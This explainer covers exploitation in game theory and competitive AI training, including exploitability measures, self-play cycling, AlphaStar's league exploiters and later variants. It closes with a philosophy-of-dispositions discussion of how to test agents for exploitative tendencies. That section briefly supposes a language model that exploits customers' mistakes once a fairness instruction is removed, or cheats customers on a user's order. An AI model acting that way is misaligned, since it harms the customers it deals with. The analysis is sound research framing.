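# Exploitative strategies and exploitative dispositions in AI agents trained by competition

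## What does it mean to exploit an opponent in a game?

In game theory, a player exploits an opponent by gaining from errors in the opponent's play. This matters in artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn by competing. Programs for chess, Go, poker and video games improve by playing enormous numbers of games against other programs, often copies of themselves. In some of these systems, engineers add rivals whose only purpose is to find and exploit another program's weaknesses. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several recent projects that train language models in a similar way.

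### Policies, rewards and opponents

A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In current systems the rule is a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable weights determine the output for each input. In *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a test platform built from old fighting games such as Street Fighter, the policy takes in a stack of small screen images and outputs a move, like a crouch or a light punch.

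A reward is a number that the designers assign to events in the game. In FightLadder, the winner of a round gets +1 and the loser gets −1. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays and collects reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Li and colleagues found that their agents learned badly from wins and losses alone, so during training they also rewarded damage dealt and penalized damage taken. Changing the balance between the two makes an agent more or less aggressive.

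With the plain +1 and −1, the fighting game is zero-sum, because the players' rewards always add up to zero. Many situations are not zero-sum. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two suspects who both lie to the police serve two years each, and two who both confess serve seven. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the partner eight. The suspects can do well or badly together, so profiting at the partner's expense is only one option. In a zero-sum game, a player can gain only at the other's expense, so the reward alone cannot distinguish playing well from taking advantage.

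The best response to an opponent, or to a mixture of opponents, is the policy that scores highest against it. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, once the opponent's policy stops changing, the opponent is just part of the environment, so an agent can learn a best response through ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent can be rewarded for winning alone, because the way to win most against a flawed opponent is to exploit its flaws.

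A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to earn at least a fixed average amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Let v be the value of the game and u(π, σ) be what policy π earns on average against opponent σ. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) define the exploitability of π as the largest value of v − u(π, σ) over all possible opponents σ. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

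### A worked example

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 a game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Mixing the three moves can't average more than the best single move, so always playing paper is a best response to this opponent.

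Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the same policy loses every game.

The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each throw at random with probability one third. Whatever the opponent does, this policy wins, draws and loses equally often, for an average score of 0. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) notes that it is the only policy in the game that no opponent can exploit.

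| Policy | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Average against always-scissors | Average against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rock-heavy opponent itself | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In this setting, "exploitative" describes a relation between a policy and an opponent. Always playing paper exploits an opponent who plays rock too often, but an opponent who always plays scissors exploits that same policy. We also can't tell from a policy alone where it came from. A learning algorithm trained against a rock-heavy opponent would arrive at always playing paper, but a programmer could also write that policy without considering the opponent.

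The strategy that best exploits one opponent is often easy to exploit itself. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25, while always-paper, which beats it, has an exploitability of 1, four times as much. A more cautious player could use always-paper in a fifth of its games and the equilibrium mixture in the rest. It would then earn 0.05 a game against the rock-heavy player and risk losing 0.2 a game to always-scissors, so the possible loss would still be four times the gain. The pattern extends to much larger games such as poker, where Johanson and colleagues call best responses "very brittle".

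Repeated play complicates this, because a policy can then depend on what the opponent has done so far. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s play matches of 1,000 throws. Many of the programs search the record of past throws for patterns. Always playing paper lost by an average of 613.5 points per match, and by 999.2 out of a possible 1,000 against its worst opponent. Random play broke even. But Greenberg, the program that won the second competition, won by an average of 288 points, and none of the 43 beat it by more than about 4.

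So a good exploiter can be hard to exploit if it can adapt. Greenberg keeps several competing predictions of the opponent's next throw and can change its play during a match, whereas always-paper never changes. But the figure of 4 points probably understates how exploitable Greenberg is. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning agents specifically to beat each program, the agents exposed more weakness on average than the 43 programs had exposed in one another.

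*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a simple way to adapt, in which a player uses the equilibrium strategy for the opening rounds and counts the opponent's throws. If 100 rounds show 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors, the player switches to scissors, which should earn about 0.35 a game if the counts are a fair guide. If the counts show no clear weakness, it is prudent to stay with the equilibrium. Exploitation depends on what the player can detect as well as on the opponent's errors. For example, an opponent who throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation produces even counts, but a player who spots the order can win every throw.

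Exploitability measures the victim's weakness, not the character of whoever profits from it. It is also a worst-case measure, so it doesn't reflect how hard the weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play, which has the same exploitability as a program that resigns every game. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win. In large games, such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with around 10^160 decision points, nobody can compute exploitability exactly. Researchers instead freeze a policy, train a new agent to beat it, and report how much that agent wins. This is a lower bound on the true exploitability because a better attacker might win more.

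### Games that go in circles

In the table, always-paper beats the rock-heavy player, always-scissors beats always-paper, and the rock-heavy player beats always-scissors. A game with loops like this is called non-transitive. Such a game may have no best player, and "stronger" has no clear meaning unless the opponent is specified.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every agent has a single rating and the result between two agents is the difference between their ratings. In such a game, an agent can do better against one opponent only by raising its own rating, which helps it equally against all opponents. It therefore doesn't matter which opponent the agent trains against, and no trick works on one opponent but fails on another. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, every symmetric zero-sum game is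 the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Most games have both parts, and opponent-specific exploits come from the cyclic part.

The cyclic part also causes trouble for self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. In the simplest version, the opponent is always the latest copy. This is appealing because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, and it has worked extremely well in chess and Go. However, it relies on an agent that beats its predecessor also beating earlier agents, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. If the first agent plays rock, training produces one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Each new agent wins every game against the one before it, but the third round of training returns to the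 original strategy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same failure as forgetting, in which the agent loses its ability to handle earlier versions of itself.

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) measured the effect in two players that repeatedly shifted their probabilities towards whichever throws were scoring better. After 5,000 steps their combined exploitability was 1.999 out of a maximum of 2, so each player was choosing a single throw almost every time. In this kind of game, the average of their play over time does approach the equilibrium, but this is of little help in practice because engineers normally keep only the last network.

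Not every game behaves like this. In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game on a three-by-four board, agents trained by plain self-play grew steadily harder to beat, and a newly trained attacker's win rate fell from 52 to 28 per cent as their training progressed. In Connect Four, the attacker's win rate stayed around 80 per cent, which Savcı takes as a sign of cycling. That is plausible but uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that self-play converges to equilibrium in games like Connect Four, where both players see everything, and *DiffFP* (2025) observes that learning can stall even in transitive games, because the network is too limited or the search gets stuck. The flat win rate could therefore reflect either cycling or stalled learning. A method designed to reduce cycling lowered the attacker's win rate to 43 per cent with the same amount of self-play, which supports Savcı's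 explanation.

The oldest remedy is to stop training only against the latest copy. In fictitious self-play, the opponent is drawn at random from all past versions, so an agent cannot do well by learning to beat the latest version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. The drawback is that the agent plays many games against old, weak opponents. A more sophisticated method, double oracle, computes the equilibrium among the policies collected so far and adds a best response to it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Starting from rock, the first best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average, even though each policy alone always loses to one of the others.

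Exploiters can thus help train a player that is hard to exploit. DeepMind used them on a large scale in AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Some of its agents trained only to beat others. An agent trained this way might learn only a strategy that works on one opponent, like always playing paper. It might instead learn a general skill at finding weaknesses, or even develop a motive to take advantage that carries over into settings where nobody trained it to compete.

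## How did AlphaStar's exploiter agents work?

StarCraft II is a two-player, real-time war game. Each player gathers resources, builds bases and armies, and tries to destroy all of the other's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Strategies have counters, which have counters too, so plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies.

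DeepMind's solution was league training, in which several kinds of agent train at the same time against a growing pool of current and saved opponents. The league was meant to produce three strong main agents, one for each race. Exploiter agents were included to find weaknesses so that further training could fix them.

### Starting from human games

The team first trained one network per race to imitate people by predicting each action the human took in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. They usually gave the network a summary of the human's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, so that it learned to follow a particular plan when given one. Extra training on 16,000 wins by very strong players raised the win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" bot from 87 to 96 per cent. The resulting agents ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

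Every agent in the league, exploiters included, started from one of these networks because trial and error alone rarely discovers a new strategy in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units long before it learns to use aircraft well.

Smaller experiments show how much the human data mattered. The team measured strength in Elo, a rating computed from match results, on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0 and the Elite bot has 603. Without human data, an agent reached 149. Imitation alone gave 936, and adding reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1,020. When the team also penalized agents for drifting away from the imitation network, it rose to 1,400. An exploiter started with a broad repertoire of human strategies and was penalized for straying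 far from it, so it didn't have to invent its attacks from nothing.

### Twelve learners and 900 saved players

After imitation learning, the agents trained by reinforcement learning in games against each other. At the end of each game, an agent received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, with no bonus for winning quickly.

Twelve agents learned at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter, which attacks the main agents, and two league exploiters, which look for weaknesses shared by the whole pool. From time to time the system saved a frozen copy of a learner and added it to the pool as a new "player". The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The three kinds of agent followed different rules:

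| | Opponents | When the system saves a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | 35% self-play; 50% prioritised matches against all saved players; 15% prioritised matches against saved main agents it can no longer beat and saved main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiters (3) | The current main agents, or earlier copies of them | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
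| League exploiters (6) | Prioritised matches against all saved players | After beating every player in the pool in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 15 per cent of its matches reserved for them goes to self-play. A new main exploiter is far weaker than the current main agents. To help it, half of its matches are against older copies of those agents while it wins fewer than 20 per cent of its games against the current ones.

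*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a later StarCraft project at the Chinese company Tencent, calculates how often these rules reset AlphaStar's exploiters. A main exploiter returned to the imitation network about every 24 hours, and a league exploiter about every two days on average. The main agents kept learning for the full 44 days.

Suppose the main agents defend poorly against an early attack. A new main exploiter sometimes attacks early, because some of the humans in its training data did. It does well in those games, so reinforcement learning makes its early attacks more frequent and more precise. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting weights. The main agents then keep playing the saved copy until they learn to defend. The reset exploiter must find a different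 attack or a better version of the old one.

### How the league chose opponents

The word "prioritised" in the table refers to a matchmaking rule. When agent A needs an opponent, the system draws a saved player B from the candidates with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over every candidate C, and f is a function that turns a win rate into a weight. The default function is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A usually loses to. A larger p concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about A's own strength. Main exploiters use it when they play older copies of the main agents, and so do main agents that are struggling.

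Suppose there are three candidates, which A beats 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, and p = 2:

| A's win rate | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Weight x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues do not give a value for p in their formula. Their main text describes weights proportional to the opponent's win rate, which corresponds to p = 1 and would give the hardest opponent 60 per cent of the games. DI-engine, an open-source library that reimplements the league, includes a squared weighting in its *starcraft player* code.

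The default squared rule matters most when an exploit is rare. Suppose a main agent beats 99 of 100 saved players 90 per cent of the time, but beats the remaining one, an exploiter, only 10 per cent of the time. If the system drew opponents evenly, the exploiter would appear in 1 per cent of games. Learning to beat it as reliably as the others would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point, so the agent would have little incentive to fix the weakness. Under the squared rule, the exploiter appears in 45 per cent of games. As the agent learns to beat it, the exploiter appears less often and other opponents appear more often.

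An exploiter that loses every game always gets the same reward of −1, so it can't tell which of its actions were better. It learns more from opponents near its own level, because it wins some of those games and loses others.

### What was an exploiter rewarded for?

An exploiter's reward does not refer to weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues write that the three types of agent "differ only in the distribution of opponents they train against", in when the system saves them and in how often it resets them. On this description, a main exploiter is an ordinary StarCraft agent that is reset often and rewarded only for beating a narrow set of opponents.

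The same paper describes an exception, in that the main agents also received extra rewards for following human strategies. The system picked a summary of the strategy used in a recorded human game and rewarded the main agent for how closely its build order, the sequence in which it constructs buildings and units, matched the human's. A separate reward covered the overall set of units, buildings and upgrades. Each reward was active 25 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues state that only AlphaStar's main agents used these strategy summaries. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, another Tencent project, Huang, Wu and colleagues also describe AlphaStar's exploiters as training without them.

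The exploiters' reward was simpler than the main agents'. Both kinds of agent were trained on the match result and a penalty for drifting from the imitation network, but main agents were sometimes also rewarded for playing like a particular human. This makes the finished agents harder to compare. If a main agent uses a wider range of strategies than an exploiter, the cause could be its wider range of opponents, its extra rewards, or both.

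DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares the exploiters to friends who practise a particular strategy with a player to expose that player's flaws, without caring whether they could beat everyone else. This fairly describes why the engineers put exploiters in the league, but not what the training rewarded. An exploiter received no reward when a main agent improved, and the improvement made the next exploiter's job harder. The reward also gives no grounds for calling an exploiter malicious, since training started from the way humans play and strengthened whatever won games against a few particular opponents.

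### Did the exploiters help?

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's main agents under anonymous accounts on the official game server, where the agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. To find out how much the exploiters contributed to this result, the team ran smaller leagues with one map and one race, and added the exploiters in stages.

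| League | Main agents' Elo | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column reports a contest between leagues, each using the mixture of its members that is hardest to beat. A higher percentage is better. Vinyals and colleagues present this result as a measure of exploitability because a league scores well only if its best mixture is hard to exploit. But the figures cover whole leagues, including the exploiters, so they don't measure how exploitable a main agent is by itself.

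The Elo gains are more direct evidence, since they concern the main agents alone. Each kind of exploiter added more than 100 points. But the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. A main agent that had trained with league exploiters may have already met similar strategies, so some of the 131 points gained by adding them could come from familiarity with the test opponents.

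Elo can also hide the problem the league was meant to solve. In a related experiment without exploiters, pure self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an even mix of self-play and prioritised matches. But an agent's win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46 per cent under pure self-play and 71 per cent under the mix. Despite its similar Elo, the self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some of its past versions.

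The main exploiters did worse as the 44 days went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. As further evidence, they report that the main agents did increasingly well against 17 agents that had never been in the league and followed strategies the team had picked by hand.

The exploiters' success may also have declined because they ran out of time, even if the weaknesses were still there. A main exploiter had about a day to catch up with opponents that had been training for weeks, and the gap grew every day. Han and colleagues note that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents, and they suggest using the computing power elsewhere. Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. They also point out that Grandmaster players easily beat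 AlphaStar in some of the published games with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base early in the game. The cannon rush was among the strategies the DeepMind team had used for its 17 test agents.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The main agents improved against opponents they had never met, which the exploiters' shortage of time alone can't explain. But the cannon rush games show that the exploiters could fail even when the main agents' defence was unsound.

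Across all the players in the pool, the team counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, and around 200 consisted only of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but going by the saving rules in the table, that alone would account for a ratio of a few dozen to one, and the actual ratio was about 15,000 to one. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, whereas exploiters beat some opponents and lost to others in no clear order. A player who always plays paper would have the same kind of record, and Vinyals and colleagues say that exploiters may find specialist strategies that are easy to exploit in turn.

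### Exploiters with longer lives

AlphaStar used 3,072 cores of Google's AI chips, which few other groups could afford. Han and colleagues had 144 graphics processors, which used training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. They first copied AlphaStar's league as faithfully as they could, but only for the Zerg race. Within a few days, the main agent settled on one of two simple early attacks, and the exploiters used few kinds of units.

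Resetting the exploiters caused much of the trouble. Training each one for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days between resets, and exploiters trained for less time were too weak to threaten the main agent. The imitation network was also weaker than DeepMind's, so exploiters had more to learn after each reset.

A new exploiter can continue from an earlier one. At the end of a training period, the system considers the saved exploiters that have no successor yet. If any of them wins between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the current main agent, the new exploiter starts from the one closest to 50 per cent. Otherwise, it starts from the original imitation network. In one example, two saved exploiters win 48 and 40 per cent of their games, so the next one continues from the exploiter that wins 48 per cent. A promising attack can therefore improve over several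 training periods, and anything else the exploiter has learned can build up too.

The team also tried always continuing from the most successful exploiter. This explored a single line of attack in depth, but when the periods were too short, it filled the pool with strong exploiters that played alike, which disrupted the main agent's training. For more variety, the team trained six extra imitation networks on games featuring particular units or tactics and used them as starting points.

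The final run lasted 57 days and saved 452 exploiters and 124 main agents. The exploiters remained competitive throughout. The main agent won all 24 games against two players at Master level, one rank below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. Han and colleagues also added hand-written rules about which units counter which and a method for steadying the main agent's learning, so the exploiters' longer lives don't explain all of the improvement. In week-long comparisons, though, the new exploiters by themselves produced a stronger main agent than the copy of AlphaStar's league did.

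Huang and colleagues kept the resets but gave many exploiters a particular build order to follow. They also trained the agents to infer what the opponent was doing.

### Rewarding the opponent's bad prospects

*Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) changed the exploiter's reward instead of its lifespan. Most of Bairamian's co-authors work at the games company Ubisoft, which wanted to retrain agents often while a game was still in development.

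A frozen main agent contains a network that estimates how well it expects to do from any position. Because the game is zero-sum, the exploiter can use the reverse of this estimate as feedback at every step instead of waiting for the end of the fight. Its reward is

R − αγ · max Q(s′, a),

where R is the ordinary reward and max Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its own prospects, assuming its best action a, in the new position s′. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, α sets how much the estimate counts, and the second term disappears when the game is over.

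In *For Honor*, a Ubisoft sword-fighting game, the researchers set the reward for winning at 10 and α at 0.01. The exploiter then loses about 0.08 when the main agent rates its own position at +8, and gains about 0.08 when the main agent rates it at −8. The researchers also suggest subtracting a constant so that the exploiter can't collect endless bonuses by prolonging the fight.

The estimate must have little weight because it is often wrong. The main agent's network learned from games against other opponents, and an exploiter looks for situations that the network misjudges. In Connect Four, the researchers paired exploiters with an opponent that evaluated positions by looking only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on those evaluations lost most of its games, but one that gave them a small weight alongside the actual game result learned faster than an exploiter without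 them.

Bairamian and colleagues ran a small league for the game *For Honor*, with no league exploiters and no human data. Every main exploiter started from random weights and had to reach an 85 per cent win rate against a frozen main agent. In 24 hours, the new design produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs, while versions that rewarded landing hits or avoiding them produced at most 9. After 100 hours, the new design had produced 16, compared with 13 when exploiters received only the match result. The main agent that trained against the new exploiters won between 66 and 80 per cent of its duels with the main agents from the other leagues.

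Those duels used the best run of each league, and nobody trained a new attacker against the winner, so they show that the winner was stronger than its rivals but not necessarily that it was hard to exploit. The change in the reward is more important here. AlphaStar's exploiters got no reward for putting an opponent in trouble unless they won, whereas Ubisoft's got a small reward for each position that their opponent evaluated as bad for itself.

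### A new exploiter against a finished league

Li and colleagues used their FightLadder platform to train new attackers against finished Street Fighter agents from several training methods. One method was a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. They compared the league with fictitious self-play, with two agents that simply learn against each other, and with policy-space response oracles, a version of double oracle that uses reinforcement learning to find each new best response.

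| Training method | Best Elo (left / right player) | New exploiter's win rate (left / right player) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Training against the built-in opponent only | not reported | 99% / 99% |

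League training produced the highest-rated agent, but it used almost three times as many training steps as any other method and gave almost no protection against a new exploiter. Human testers could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

During training, the league had looked much more robust. At the stage that Li and colleagues chart, the left-hand main agent was beating every right-hand player in the pool, including the league's own exploiters, except the current right-hand main agent. An exploiter inside a league trains against an opponent that keeps changing and may run out of time, whereas the new exploiter could train against a frozen agent until it stopped improving. This supports the more cautious reading of AlphaStar's declining exploiters, since a main agent can defeat every exploiter in its league and still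 lose to a new one.

A new exploiter wouldn't necessarily beat AlphaStar 94 per cent of the time. The Street Fighter league was far smaller and its agents had no human games to learn from, so its exploiters probably covered far fewer strategies. AlphaStar's own results don't settle the question either. Vinyals and colleagues point out that their matches against humans don't directly measure how exploitable the system is under repeated play.

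### League training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the main parts of AlphaStar's league, which are a pool of frozen opponents and some rule for choosing among them, but there is no standard set of exploiters. A chapter of Zihan Ding's Princeton thesis of May 2026, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, lists league training and policy-space response oracles among the state-of-the-art methods for competitive games. The chapter reprints the Street Fighter study from 2024, so it is only weak evidence of current practice. Researchers often drop league exploiters first. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, dropped them to save computing power and kept a main exploiter that they reset in every generation, as the Ubisoft team did.

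Researchers have also used exploiters outside purely competitive games. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trains groups of agents to share resources fairly and to resist a free-rider that takes more than its share. An unprotected group scores 6 on the paper's measure of exploitability. Training against a fixed adversary that always claims the resource lowered the score to between 1.90 and 2.24, and training against a growing pool of learned exploiters lowered it to between 1.20 and 1.51. A fixed adversary doesn't teach the group when resistance is worthwhile, and the learned exploiters helped most where competition for the resource was most wasteful.

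*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a league to train a poker agent that is itself meant to exploit weak opponents. The agent trains against strong past versions of itself, a changing collection of recent copies, and deliberately weak players that imitate common human mistakes. AlphaStar's exploiters, by contrast, were training partners, and the agents DeepMind entered against humans were those that had learned to withstand them.

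## What separates an exploitative strategy from an exploitative disposition?

A StarCraft exploiter that reliably beats the main agents has found an exploitative strategy, meaning a policy that gains from one opponent's errors. People use "exploitative" for at least three other things, which the exploiter might also have: a skill at finding errors in new opponents, a tendency to use weaknesses wherever they appear, and a motive for using them. An exploitative disposition is the tendency, and a motive would be one possible cause of it.

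An agent can have an exploitative strategy without the ability to find weaknesses, that ability without a disposition to exploit them, and that disposition without a motive. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats an opponent who favors rock, but the policy can't find weaknesses in other opponents. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computer systems, are expert at finding weaknesses, but they report them instead of stealing. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common bacterium, rarely troubles healthy people but infects burns, damaged lungs and plants. It takes advantage of weak hosts in many settings without any motive.

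A motive can also exist without the skill. For example, someone may want to exploit beginners at cards but be unable to recognize them. Most experiments on competitive agents report win rates. A high win rate shows that a policy works against certain opponents, but it is much weaker evidence about skill, tendency or motive.

An agent's motive for exploiting an opponent's mistakes could be a preference for winning or a preference for taking advantage. Agents with these two preferences behave alike in most competitive games, but one that favours taking advantage will exploit mistakes even when it would do better to leave them alone.

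### Triggers, masks and finks

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Philosophers describe such a disposition by a trigger, like being struck, and a manifestation, like breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that everyday words like "fragile" don't specify the trigger or the manifestation. Twisting or shaking can also break a fragile thing, and a fragile house of cards collapses instead of shattering.

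"Exploitative" is also hard to define precisely. A plausible trigger for the disposition is meeting someone with a weakness that the agent can detect and profit from, and a plausible manifestation is profiting at that person's expense. But suppose a collector pays the asking price for a vase that the seller has badly undervalued. People disagree about whether that is exploitation. Experimenters have to settle such cases before they run a test, or the result will depend on how they label the cases afterwards.

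The simplest theory of dispositions, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. This suggests that we could easily test an AI agent for an exploitative disposition by presenting a weakness and seeing whether the agent uses it. The theory has some well-known counterexamples, which show how this test can go wrong.

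A mask keeps a disposition from manifesting without removing it. A glass in thick packing wouldn't break if struck, yet it still seems fragile. A language model instructed to treat everyone fairly might leave a customer's mistake alone, then exploit the same mistake once the instruction is gone. A mimicker produces the manifestation without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates styrofoam and tears up any dish he hears. A model that cheats a customer only because its user ordered it to may likewise show exploitative behavior without having an exploitative disposition.

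A different problem is that a test can create the disposition it is supposed to detect. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device, an "electro-fink", that makes the wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but until then it isn't live. Similarly, if researchers move an exploiter to a new game and let it train there, it may learn to exploit the new opponents from scratch, even if it had no disposition to exploit them before the test.

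David Lewis responded to Martin by also requiring that the object have some internal property which, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the trigger to cause the manifestation. In a neural network, the obvious candidate for this property is the weights, so a test for a disposition should freeze them.

Freezing a language model's weights isn't enough, because the model also adapts to the current conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The older of two ChatGPT versions made higher offers as proposer if it had already played the responder, while the newer version's offers didn't change. A test should therefore also start from a fresh conversation, or researchers may be measuring what the model picked up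 earlier in the same one.

Lewis's condition deals with finks but not obviously with masks. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C occurs. The glass is fragile, even when packed in a box, because it would break in enough of the cases where something strikes it. Their account also allows for degrees, which is convenient for experiments. One agent is more exploitative than another if it takes advantage in a larger share of cases.

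An agent's overall rate of exploitation depends on the mix of settings in which it is tested. Suppose an agent takes advantage of the other party in all of 80 poker hands and none of 20 business negotiations. Its overall rate is 80 per cent, but it would have been 20 per cent with 20 hands and 80 negotiations. No mix is neutral, so a single average is easy to misread, and researchers should report the rate for each setting.

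### Whose disposition is it?

Lewis also held that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two objects with the same internal make-up have the same dispositions. Park lists Mark Johnston and George Molnar as agreeing with him, and Jennifer McKitrick as the leading opponent. One of McKitrick's examples is a key that loses its power to open a particular door when someone changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. Park rejects her case for extrinsic dispositions, and the dispute continues.

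Whichever side is right, a strategy's power to beat a particular opponent depends partly on the opponent, just as the key's power to open the door depends partly on the lock. When AlphaStar's main agents learned to defend against a saved exploiter, the exploiter stopped winning even though its weights hadn't changed. Lewis discusses a related case in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), a disc that would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. We could say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair is disposed to react when brought together. He thinks that in simple cases it doesn't matter which we say.

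The distinction matters for exploiters because a win against one opponent may be due more to that opponent's weakness than to anything in the exploiter. To attribute an exploitative disposition to the agent, researchers need to keep the agent fixed and change everything else.

How much else has to change depends on how broad the disposition is meant to be. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished single-track dispositions, which always show themselves in much the same way, from dispositions with many tracks. The habit of smoking cigarettes is single-track. Pride has many tracks, and Ryle remarks that Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a great many situations to convey her particular kind of pride. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett contrasts vanity with a bank's obligations to a depositor. A contract can list everything the bank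 must do and when, but Dennett thinks Ryle was right not to attempt such a list for vanity.

An exploitative disposition in the broad sense would produce different behavior in different situations, such as attacking early, bluffing, hiding a defect from a buyer or pressing someone who is in a hurry. So no single experiment can establish that an agent has one.

Counting a disposition's tracks (the different ways it shows itself) is difficult because one word can cover several dispositions. "Poisonous" can mean poisonous to people or poisonous to dogs, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* treats these as different dispositions. Similarly, an agent that exploits beginners at poker and impatient buyers in a market might have one broad disposition or two unrelated habits. A broad disposition would be more likely if the agent also exploited people in settings unlike either, or if weakening the behaviour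 in one setting weakened it in the other.

### Do people have broad dispositions?

Some philosophers doubt that even humans have character traits this broad. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that people are far too quick to explain behaviour by character and that they overlook the situation. John Doris developed the argument in *Lack of Character* (2002), drawing on decades of experiments in social psychology.

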